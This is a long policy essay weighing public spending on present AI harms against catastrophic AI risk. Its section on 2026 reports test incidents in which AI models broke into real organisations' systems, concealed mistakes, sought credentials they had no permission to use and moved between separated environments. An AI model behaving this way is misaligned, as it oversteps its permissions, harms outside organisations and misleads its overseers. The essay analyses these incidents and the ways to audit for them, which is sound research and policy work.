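The case for putting present harms first does not depend on the distraction hypothesis, because a legislature with money for one new office would have to choose even if talk of extinction took nothing from other causes. Five separate arguments favour spending the money on present harms: the evidence is better, people already harmed have a claim to help, companies should answer for their everyday conduct, regulators learn by practice, and AI may change society slowly enough to leave time for other dangers. The last argument has held up least well, because criminals and AI laboratories can adopt AI sooner than the rest of the economy.

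### Harms that officials can count

Officials can count many present harms before and after they try a remedy. Online fraud suits this approach because victims usually know how much they lost. Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its annual *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). For the first time, the report counts complaints involving AI separately. There were 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. The average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) describes how scammers clone voices, forge identity documents and fake videos of public figures or relatives.

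Enforcement against this kind of crime can save more money than it costs. In Operation Level Up, the FBI warns people whom scammers have drawn into fake cryptocurrency investments. It has reached more than 8,000 victims and cut their losses by more than $500 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about $60,000 per victim. If further warnings worked as well, the savings from about 160 of them would cover an extra $10 million in spending, which is as much as CAISI's whole annual budget.

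Further warnings might work less well, since agents may have found the easiest cases first. The FBI also has to estimate how much victims would otherwise have sent, and the programme covers cryptocurrency scams whether or not they use AI. But to make even a rough estimate like this for an office that tests frontier models, someone would first have to guess the probability of a catastrophe.

An older case from medicine shows how a regulator could catch a harm early. Epic, a hospital records software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain the fault in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed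 antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already spotted. A regulator could require a trial on each hospital's past patients, using only what staff knew before the diagnosis, and then count how many more cases a corrected tool caught.

Forecasts of catastrophe have no such check. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, like the accidents a car insurer uses to set prices, or an exact model, like the odds in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so forecasters offer personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "speculative" for the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intent with disastrous results. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid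 YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further measurements ruled out that impact.

The asteroid example is also a good reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Astronomers responded to the uncertain 2% estimate by taking more measurements. If research can show whether a danger is real, that is a reason to fund the research, including tests of frontier models. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the asteroid with nuclear war, whose probability is unlikely to become much clearer with further observation, but governments still spend a great deal to prevent nuclear war.

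A funder who insisted on good numbers would also neglect many present harms. The FBI's count of AI-related fraud depends on victims realising that a scammer used AI, and the best voice clones go unnoticed. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau thinks its figures may be too low. It could confirm AI's role in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams. If AI played a part in half of those losses, the total for AI-related fraud would be about $4.6 billion, five times the official figure.

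Totals in dollars also give more weight to people who had money to lose. One retired dentist who loses $40,000 counts as much as 40 cleaners who lose $1,000 each. A biased hiring tool adds little to these totals, because the people it rejects seldom find out why. A funder who waited for measured losses would never pay to prevent a disaster that had not happened before.

Measurement is more useful for choosing between remedies for the same harm than for ranking different harms. It can also correct near-term forecasts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) note that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened, while the delusions that some chatbot users developed surprised most observers.

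But good tests of remedies are rarer than this argument implies. Colorado repealed its AI discrimination law before it took effect, so nobody learned whether it would have reduced discrimination. In India, an automated system run by the telecoms department had disconnected 880,000 SIM cards by July 2026, up from 820,000 eleven months earlier. Complaints about spam calls and messages still rose by about 40%, according to Malu, Nath and Barik in *India leads in AI adoption, but can it lead in AI expertise?* The number of disconnected cards measures enforcement activity, not whether fewer people lost money.

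### What governments owe people already harmed

The argument from justice starts with the rights of the worst-treated people, because some of them are hard to count. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group based in Berlin and Zurich, makes this argument in a position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). Loi, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously and reject AGI only as the "sole focus" of policy, a position that even a funder who spent 80% of its budget on catastrophic risk could accept. But AlgorithmWatch concentrates its own work on harms that exist now or will soon, and most of the paper explains why.

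The paper mainly argues against a calculation used by some advocates of work on extinction, who multiply a small probability by the enormous number of people who might live in the future. The result is so large that no injury to people alive today could ever outweigh it. Loi and colleagues accept that future people matter, but deny that people's moral worth can be added up in this way. They hold that benefits elsewhere do not simply cancel a violation of someone's basic rights. If a welfare office's software wrongly stops a disabled woman's payments, the office owes her a correction, even if the same money would do more good in a biosecurity laboratory.

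This is a good objection to totals that depend on trillions of future lives. It is much weaker against the fear of a catastrophe in the next ten years, which would kill people who are already alive, many of them poor and powerless. They have rights too, and a government can owe them protection from an engineered pandemic even if it gives no weight to future people. We can't tell in advance who would die, but we can't tell whose lives a vaccination programme will save either, and few people think that makes the programme optional.

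The argument from justice is strongest when the government itself does the damage. A state that cuts off someone's income through faulty software is wronging that person, which is usually worse than failing to prevent a wrong by somebody else. It has a similar duty to people it has already promised to protect, such as workers covered by discrimination law. Governments should therefore pay to correct their own errors, hear complaints and enforce the rights they have already granted before they consider other spending. The argument is a much weaker guide to how they should spend money beyond that.

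### Rules for everyday conduct

Loi and colleagues also suspect that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies, because profits are safe if superintelligent AI stays under control and irrelevant if it kills everyone. A company can therefore pay for research on extinction, look responsible and keep selling the same products, whereas rules on biased hiring tools or manipulative chatbots would affect what it sells this year. The frontier laws in California and New York do leave out some present harms, such as a chatbot that encourages one user after another to self-harm.

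The paper also offers some evidence of influence. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's forums on AI. This shows that the funder had access, but not what the fellow recommended or whether the forums would otherwise have spent more time on everyday harms.

The law can hold companies responsible for both kinds of harm, though. California's frontier law does not protect OpenAI from Florida's suit, which relies on ordinary consumer law. The danger is greater when a bill on catastrophic risk also cancels other rules, so people who care about present harms should examine most closely the clauses that override state law. Some rules on catastrophic risk are also inconvenient for companies. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's most advanced models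 in June 2026, customers lost access for more than two weeks, and a ban on advanced development would cost companies far more. A rule's cost to a company depends mainly on how strict the rule is, whichever harm it addresses.

Holding companies accountable for present harms can make the safer company win. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how Cruise, a self-driving car firm with a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. They also describe how Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a lax safety culture. They think safety decided these outcomes. It is hard to be sure with so few companies, and Waymo also had Google's money. But the power to revoke a licence clearly gave regulators leverage over Cruise that asking it to publish a plan would not have.

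### Practice before the hard cases

Regulators may need practice on ordinary cases before they can manage extreme ones. To audit a hiring tool, an agency has to obtain a company's data, employ people who understand it, and defend its findings in court. An agency that has never done this will probably struggle when it first has to tell a powerful developer to switch off a model.

Transport is Narayanan and Kapoor's best example. In the early decades of the car, people did not think safety was the manufacturer's job, and the standards that seem obvious now took about a century to develop. Aviation regulators could hold AI to existing safety standards because they already had the power to punish airlines and manufacturers. Social media regulators had no such history and were slow to act, partly because a teenager's depression is much harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm than a crash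 is to faulty brakes. Some uses of AI will resemble cars and others social media, so experience regulating one kind will not always help with the other.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that American government has become bad at ordinary policymaking because so many people can block a decision, and that this makes emergency powers look attractive. As of May, even measures that people on both sides of the AI debate support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers, had led to no concrete federal action. A government that got better at routine work would have less need of emergency powers.

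Loi and colleagues go further and suggest that neglecting present harms could itself lead to catastrophe. In their account, rights violations weaken democracies, weak democracies cooperate badly, and countries that can't cooperate fail to stop a global threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, but concede that part of the case needs more research. Each step is at least as hard to measure as the forecasts they criticise, so anyone who dismisses those forecasts for lack of data should be equally wary of this argument.

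The main weakness of the learning argument is that much of the skill does not carry over. A specialist who can find bias in hiring records can't tell whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work. The EU's AI Office already supervises the developers of the most powerful models, without waiting to learn from ordinary cases, while several member states have yet to appoint the regulators who will police everyday uses. Learning from mistakes also requires people to survive them. American regulators could add new automatic trading halts after the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices plunged within minutes, because the stock market had survived.

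Legal powers, inspection methods and court precedents developed for present harms carry over to long-term risks, so it matters which present harms an agency works on. An agency that tests whether a chatbot's safeguards against self-harm hold up over a long conversation has to examine a general-purpose model and argue with its developer about the results. It would learn more about frontier models from that than from checking a lender's simple scoring formula, though the lender's customers may need help just as much.

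### Does slow adoption leave time to adapt?

The last argument is that AI may change society more slowly than its methods improve. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: inventing new AI methods, building useful products, people and firms adopting them, and their spread through society, which they call diffusion. New methods can arrive quickly, but the later stages depend on how fast organisations change. Electricity barely affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to rebuild their plants around production lines to gain much from it. Generative AI looked similar at first. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

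If AI spreads over decades, governments can respond to harms as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that discrimination, job losses, inequality and concentrated power would then matter far more than catastrophe, because these harms come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, takes their thesis to imply that safety laws aimed at AGI would be premature. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to become far more advanced than those of 2025, so a much more capable model would not be enough to refute their thesis.

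By late 2026, the evidence on ordinary businesses still fitted their view fairly well. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts with claimed solutions to 377 open questions in mathematics, while mainstream firms were adopting AI slowly. The columnist's own bank still had no chatbot that could reliably sort out a funds transfer. In surveys collected in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62% of people reported using generative AI in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users used it every day. One survey of use at work found a fall, while two others found a rise towards 50%. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), that the large effects would still take decades.

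AI that could improve itself might overcome these limits. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and their collaborators gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing and six days. The papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' attempts. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, and each spent less than half of its budget for calls to AI models. But the experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts and may have preferred their own approach. The experiment also dates from August, and laboratories have released stronger models since, so it is weak evidence about what AI could do by December.

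The slow-diffusion argument is weaker for misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, because an attacker does not have to retrain staff, satisfy a regulator or redesign a factory. They therefore apply it to jobs, and for misuse they argue instead that defenders can keep up if society invests in resilience. Malu and colleagues think India adopted AI very quickly for cybercrime while useful applications lagged behind. They give no rate of adoption for either, but the FBI's $893 million suggests that American criminals adopted AI without waiting for banks to do so. Slow diffusion could even make misuse more dangerous. If a criminal gang can use a new model on the day of its release but a hospital takes three years to approve better defences, the hospital is exposed in the meantime.

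AI can also do damage before anyone adopts it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. But in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), one was a research model that the company did not intend for general release. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

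Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that these were ordinary security failures with ordinary remedies, the first being to cut off the internet connection. But a laboratory has its newest and most capable model before anyone else does, so decades of slow adoption elsewhere give it no extra time to get those remedies right.

Slow diffusion is therefore a better reason for patience about some present harms than about catastrophe. If offices take 20 years to reorganise around AI, governments have time to retrain workers and adjust taxes as jobs change. They have much less time to prepare for AI-assisted fraud, attacks on hospitals or models that escape a test, whether the damage is small or enormous.

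## What is the case for giving priority to catastrophic risks?

The main argument for giving priority to catastrophic risks is the scale of the potential harm. If a disaster could kill billions of people, a programme that makes it even slightly less likely could save more lives than almost anything else a government funds. This argument does not depend on giving weight to distant generations, and it can hold even when the probability of catastrophe is quite uncertain. Doubt about whether safety programmes reduce the risk weakens it much more, because nobody has measured their effect.

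### The expected-value argument

A programme's expected benefit is the product of three numbers:

benefit = probability of catastrophe × share of that risk the programme removes × size of the loss

Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and a $1 billion programme would cut that risk to 0.99%. The programme would avert 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 expected deaths, at a cost of $1,250 each. The 800,000 is an average over possible outcomes. The programme has a 1-in-10,000 chance of saving everyone, and otherwise it saves nobody.

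That price would be lower than the cost of saving a life through the best charities. *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts that cost at about $5,000 for charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. Governments will pay far more. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million, based on what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

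If the programme were a thousand times less effective, it would avert 800 expected deaths at $1.25 million each, which is less than a tenth of the department's figure but 250 times the charities' price. A government that counted every life in the world equally would still fund the programme, but a foundation that could buy malaria nets instead would not.

A government that counted only its own citizens might also refuse to fund the weaker programme. About 330 million of the world's 8 billion people are American, so the programme would prevent only 33 expected American deaths. Each would cost $30 million to prevent, more than twice what the department would pay. The probability and size of the disaster are the same in all these cases, so the decision depends on how well the programme works and whose lives the funder counts.

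### Counting only people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the ordinary cost-benefit test for safety rules rather than the argument from trillions of future lives. They think that argument goes too far because it would justify heavy sacrifices by living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" proposes measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. It estimates that they would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, averting 181,500 expected American deaths. Even with a low value of $7 million per life and a steep discount for later benefits, it puts the benefit at $646 billion. About 80% of that,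 or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive.

AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the total is little help in judging whether AI work is worth funding by itself. At the same values, $10 billion for AI would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, enough to prevent a catastrophe in one of every 65,000 worlds like ours. It is still a guess that the spending would achieve this, even if such a small reduction sounds easy. Shulman and Thornley support their own figure of 0.1 points with a similar thought experiment rather than a measurement.

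*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers only AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, giving no weight to future generations. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk was worthwhile in 65% of the simulations, and no spending was worthwhile in 33%. One per cent of American GDP is about $280 billion, roughly 150 times what Manifund's 13 funders expected to give in 2026.

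These results look too high on Jones's own assumptions. In the baseline case, Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That would cost about $85,000 per person, but at $10 million per life, the quarter-point cut is worth only $25,000 per person. The draft's totals are large because its equations compare ten years of risk reduction with one year of cost. With that corrected, the baseline case justifies no spending.

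That would be a reason to stop only if Jones's guess about effectiveness were right, and other writers assume something very different.

| Calculation | Assumed cost of cutting the risk by 0.01 points | Cost per American death averted | Cost per death averted worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative programme | $1bn | $30,000 | $1,250 |
| Shulman and Thornley's package | $40bn | $2.2m | $80,000 |
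| Illustrative programme, 1,000 times weaker | $1,000bn | $30m | $1.25m |
| Jones's baseline | $1,100bn | $34m | $1.4m |

The assumed price of safety rises more than a thousandfold from the first row to the last, and no experiment supports these figures. If each life is valued at $14.2 million, all four rows pass a cost-benefit test when lives worldwide are counted, but the last two fail when only American lives are counted.

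In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even if the risk is as low as the most optimistic experts believe. But they assume that this would eliminate the risk completely, which no available policy can guarantee.

### Reasons to act early

Catastrophes can also be impossible to undo. A legislature that regulates hiring software badly can amend the law the following year, though the people it failed may never recover their lost wages. No correction would be possible after human extinction, or after AI systems had taken permanent control. This irreversibility is a reason to spend more on prevention than the death toll alone would justify. It also counts against preventive measures that are themselves hard to reverse, such as a permanent ban on a technology that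 might cure diseases.

Preventing a catastrophe takes preparation that a government can't complete in the week after a warning, such as recruiting biologists who know how to test a frontier model or passing a licensing law. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. Because nobody knows how fast AI will advance, they suggest rules that tighten automatically when models reach set levels of capability and relax if progress slows.

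By one estimate, only 1–3% of publications on AI concerned safety. An extra researcher or dollar tends to achieve more in a neglected field, because the first people to work on a problem can usually take the most promising projects. Safety is still neglected compared with the effort to make AI more capable. But private donors already give far more to catastrophic risk than to present harms, so a foundation choosing between the two can't assume that catastrophic risk is more neglected.

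Governments tend to pay for relief after a disaster but not for preparation before it. Voters notice relief more than preparation, because they can't see a disaster that never happened. In 2019, before Covid-19 appeared, a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. It put the cost of adequate preparation in most countries at $1 to $2 per person per year, or perhaps $8 billion to $16 billion worldwide. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of those recommendations.

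Shulman and Thornley use Covid-19 to show the value of reducing pandemic risk. They cite an estimate that it cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad occur about once a century, which implies a 1% chance each year. Cutting that chance by a fifth would therefore be worth $32 billion a year to the United States alone, more than the pandemic measures they propose would cost.

Governments neglected the risk of pandemics even though they had a historical record and cost estimates, so their neglect of AI catastrophe is poor evidence that the danger is small. But the comparison supports work on AI-assisted pandemics better than work on AI takeover, because an AI-assisted pandemic would resemble past disasters, while there is no historical record from which to estimate how often AI takeovers occur.

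### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

The worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price proposed the slogan "big bang, low bar" for this basic rule of risk management. The main example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals warned that the seals could fail in cold weather. NASA officials objected to the warning, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

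Because an AI catastrophe could kill eight billion people, Price looked to a strict safety standard, that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. At a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction, the expected loss would be 800 lives, and eliminating the risk would be worth about $11 billion at the Department of Transportation's value per life. The comparison is loose because airlines learned their accident rate from millions of flights, and humanity can't develop superintelligence millions of times.

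Price's rule also puts a heavier burden of proof on people who want to set the danger aside. They must show that it is extremely unlikely, while people who want to investigate it need only show that it might not be. Similarly, an emergency room admits many patients who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because sending one real case home is much worse.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks preventing AI catastrophe deserves no money, but it doesn't establish how much it deserves, or that a new office should test frontier models before it audits hiring software. Price wanted a community that works on both short-term and long-term risks.

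### A third of the research budget

In the version of their paper that *Science* published in May 2024, Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. That third would cover work on reducing bias as well as work on catastrophic risks. They did not derive the figure from an estimate of what the money would achieve.

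In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) recalls that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence, over four years.

The figures published since then are well below a third, though they measure different things. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that a business intelligence firm identified 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four leading laboratories, or about 3%. Three of the laboratories called the estimates too low but gave no figures of their own. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that safety monitoring, which is only one kind of safety work, used 6% to 12% of its computing resources, depending on the type of research.

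Anthropic has since gone further, moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the delay.

Some newer proposals would reserve a minimum share of computing power, rather than money, for safety research. Gan modelled whether that share should come from customers or from the researchers who make AI more capable. Shifting computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. But the model assumes both the starting probabilities and how much safety research can reduce them. A regulator could therefore use it to help decide whose computing power to redirect, but not as evidence that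 safety research works.

### What happened in 2026

AI models broke into several real organisations' systems during tests in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main cases. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's models attacked three organisations, and a Meta model hacked another company in a security test. Google disclosed in September, after questions from *The Wall Street Journal*, that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two.

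OpenAI also disclosed six less dramatic incidents from the previous six months. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, OpenAI's models had concealed mistakes, sought credentials they had no permission to use, and communicated between test environments that the company meant to keep separate.

People disagree about how much the models are to blame. According to a critic quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic first told Congress that a misconfigured test explained its incidents better than misaligned goals did, then backed away from that claim. Its September review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, judged the behaviour misaligned. The review found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not attempted concealment.

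Two sceptics writing in Breakthrough Journal emphasise the test conditions. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards, given the agents impossible tasks and confined them in a poorly secured environment. The agents had also learned in training that undetected cheating was rewarded. The sceptics compare such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft until something breaks, and see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released products with reasonable safeguards.

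The sceptics are right that the incidents don't show a model trying to take over the world, and the incidents can't be used to estimate the probability that one will. Anthropic found its first three cases in a search of 141,000 test runs, which suggests that such break-ins are rare, although many of those runs may have given the model no way to reach the internet. But the incidents do show that models will break into real systems to finish a task, and that leading developers can fail to contain them. A company with 30,000 agents at work, as Anthropic had in August, has to worry about rare behaviour. A criminal could use the same skills to attack a hospital, and even the sceptics think misuse of AI could be catastrophic.

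Capabilities are also improving quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, on mostly software tasks. It had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. This is good evidence that governments have little time to prepare for more capable systems, but not evidence about what those systems will try to do or whether developers will be able to stop them.

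Experts have estimated the danger directly, but their estimates are opinions. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in November 2026 that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% over a century, which combines a 50% chance of human-level AI with a 20% chance that such AI would lead to existential catastrophe.

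These figures cover different events and different periods, so averaging them would make little sense. Shulman and Thornley also note that researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly when the wording changed slightly. The estimates show that many people who know the technology well think the risk is far higher than Price's 1 in 10 million, but they don't establish whether it is 1% or 20%.

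### Invented probabilities and tiny chances

Narayanan and Kapoor fairly object that forecasts of catastrophic AI risk have neither a track record nor an exact model behind them. Price replies that *Challenger*'s engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that doing nothing is also a choice. A funder who ignores the risk is acting as if its probability were close to zero, an estimate no better supported than 1%.

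A funder can also calculate how likely extinction must be for a programme to break even. Suppose the US government counts only American lives, at $14.2 million each. The original $1 billion programme, which removes a hundredth of the risk, breaks even if the probability of extinction is about 1 in 47,000. Few people could be confident that it is lower than that. Doubt about the probability matters much more for the version that is a thousand times weaker, because it breaks even at about 2%, and reasonable people disagree about whether the risk is that high.

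Regulators could instead try to do without probabilities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that precaution can mean finding the cheapest way to guard against a catastrophe, without first weighing AI's benefits against the odds of one. This is its reply to the argument that governments should not regulate AI on the grounds of existential risk, because that risk is disputed while the benefits are certain. The approach would help a government choose between two ways of testing models, but not between testing models and enforcing discrimination law.

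The opposite objection is that a large enough imagined loss, however improbable, could justify almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. It came up in an argument over particle colliders, which some critics feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) criticises an earlier calculation for valuing each life at only $50,000 because the risk was so small. When the paper applies the standard figure of $5 million per life to everyone on Earth, the result looks extremely unfavourable to the colliders.

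Counting only living people limits this problem, because the loss can't exceed 8 billion lives. At $14.2 million each, those lives are worth about $114 quadrillion, so removing a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction is worth about $114,000. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers a much stricter standard for a collider, a probability well below one in a thousand trillion per year, and concedes that some cost-benefit analyses would find it excessive. Removing a one-in-a-thousand-trillion annual risk would be worth about $114 a year. The limit disappears if the calculation includes trillions of possible future people, which is another reason to leave them out. In any case, as Price points out, the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny.

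### Does the money reduce the risk?

The most serious objection is that nobody has shown that safety spending makes a catastrophe less likely. The tests that a new office would run can sometimes reveal a dangerous ability, but Bengio and colleagues warn that they can't reliably rule one out, so a clean result might falsely reassure a government. Several of the 2026 break-ins happened during security tests meant to reveal such dangers. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, as Gan notes, and could bring the danger closer.

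Funders can never directly measure whether they have prevented an extinction, but they can measure some of the steps towards preventing one. Testers could plant a hidden fault in a model and record how often an auditing team finds it. A laboratory could time how long its staff take to notice an agent leaving a test environment, or hire outsiders to try to steal a model. Bad results would be a strong reason to move the money elsewhere, possibly to present harms, although good results would not prove that the risk had fallen. The ability to run such tests supports increasing the budget as results come in, rather than committing it all on the basis of an expected-value calculation.

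### When delay costs lives

Some measures against catastrophe work by slowing AI down. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that delay also leads to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeds, it lowers everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. Launching it now rather than never raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. This threshold is so high mainly because the model assumes 1,400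 years of life after success. If success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

If people can also wait while safety improves, Bostrom's models often favour a delay of months or a few years. In many of them, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, because researchers would learn most from studying the real system. Growiec and Prettner are far more cautious and would accept a one-off extinction risk only below 0.28%, even if transformative AI raised economic growth to 30% a year. The gap between 0.28% and 97% comes from different assumptions about AI's benefits and how to value them, not from different evidence about the danger.

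If superintelligence would have prevented all of the world's 170,000 deaths a day, delaying it by a year would mean 62 million more deaths, or 0.8% of the world's population. By this rough calculation, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points, or 0.4 points if superintelligence would have saved only half of those people.

Advocates of catastrophic-risk work can't easily dismiss these deaths. Bostrom counts only people who already exist, as Shulman and Thornley do when they calculate the benefit to living Americans, so anyone who relies on their argument also has to count the deaths caused by delay. Bostrom's earlier work shows that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count. He also says the new models do not by themselves support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could move AI development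 to less careful countries or into military programmes.

Much of the work that funders are considering would not delay AI. Better disease surveillance, stronger protection against model theft and faster detection of escaped agents could all reduce the risk no matter when AI is launched. If Bostrom is right about the harm of waiting, this work is more valuable, because it lowers the risk without delaying cures.

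## Which policies work against both kinds of risk, and where do they conflict?

Incident reporting, outside audits, liability rules and public technical staff can all reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk. Whether a particular law does both usually depends on details such as how many people must be hurt before a company has to report an accident. California's frontier law and the main federal proposals are written to cover mostly extreme harms. The two agendas conflict more directly over open-weight models, which anyone can download, and over federal rules that override state ones.

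### The claim that nobody has to choose

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) make the fullest case that addressing one kind of risk helps address the other. They start with red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. The same sessions can show whether the model produces abusive text, how easily a user can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. Legislators can also respond to a new danger more quickly by amending a law passed for today's harms than by starting from nothing.

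The rest of the argument is political. A legislator who has never worried about discrimination might support broad AI regulation out of fear of catastrophe. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) compare AI to climate change in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law review article behind the shorter piece, because people who accept the long-term danger of warming are also likely to recognise the damage from today's extreme weather, and vice versa.

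The climate comparison works better for attention than for policy. Extreme weather and long-term warming have the same cause, so cutting emissions reduces both. A biased hiring tool and a model that helps someone grow a virus have much less in common, and fixing one does nothing about the other. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose regulating AI as a technology, including government approval of new systems before release, in addition to passing narrower laws. The office that approves systems would still have to decide which dangers to test for first.

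The two camps share some opponents. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) collects demands that governments wait for better evidence. Jacob Helberg, discussing the US administration's priorities, said there had not been "massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made nearly the same complaint about existential risk. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (2024), Arnold and Toner mention a venture capitalist's manifesto that lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy".

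### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

People can support the same policy for different reasons. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term they borrow from constitutional law. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose supporters could agree on a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

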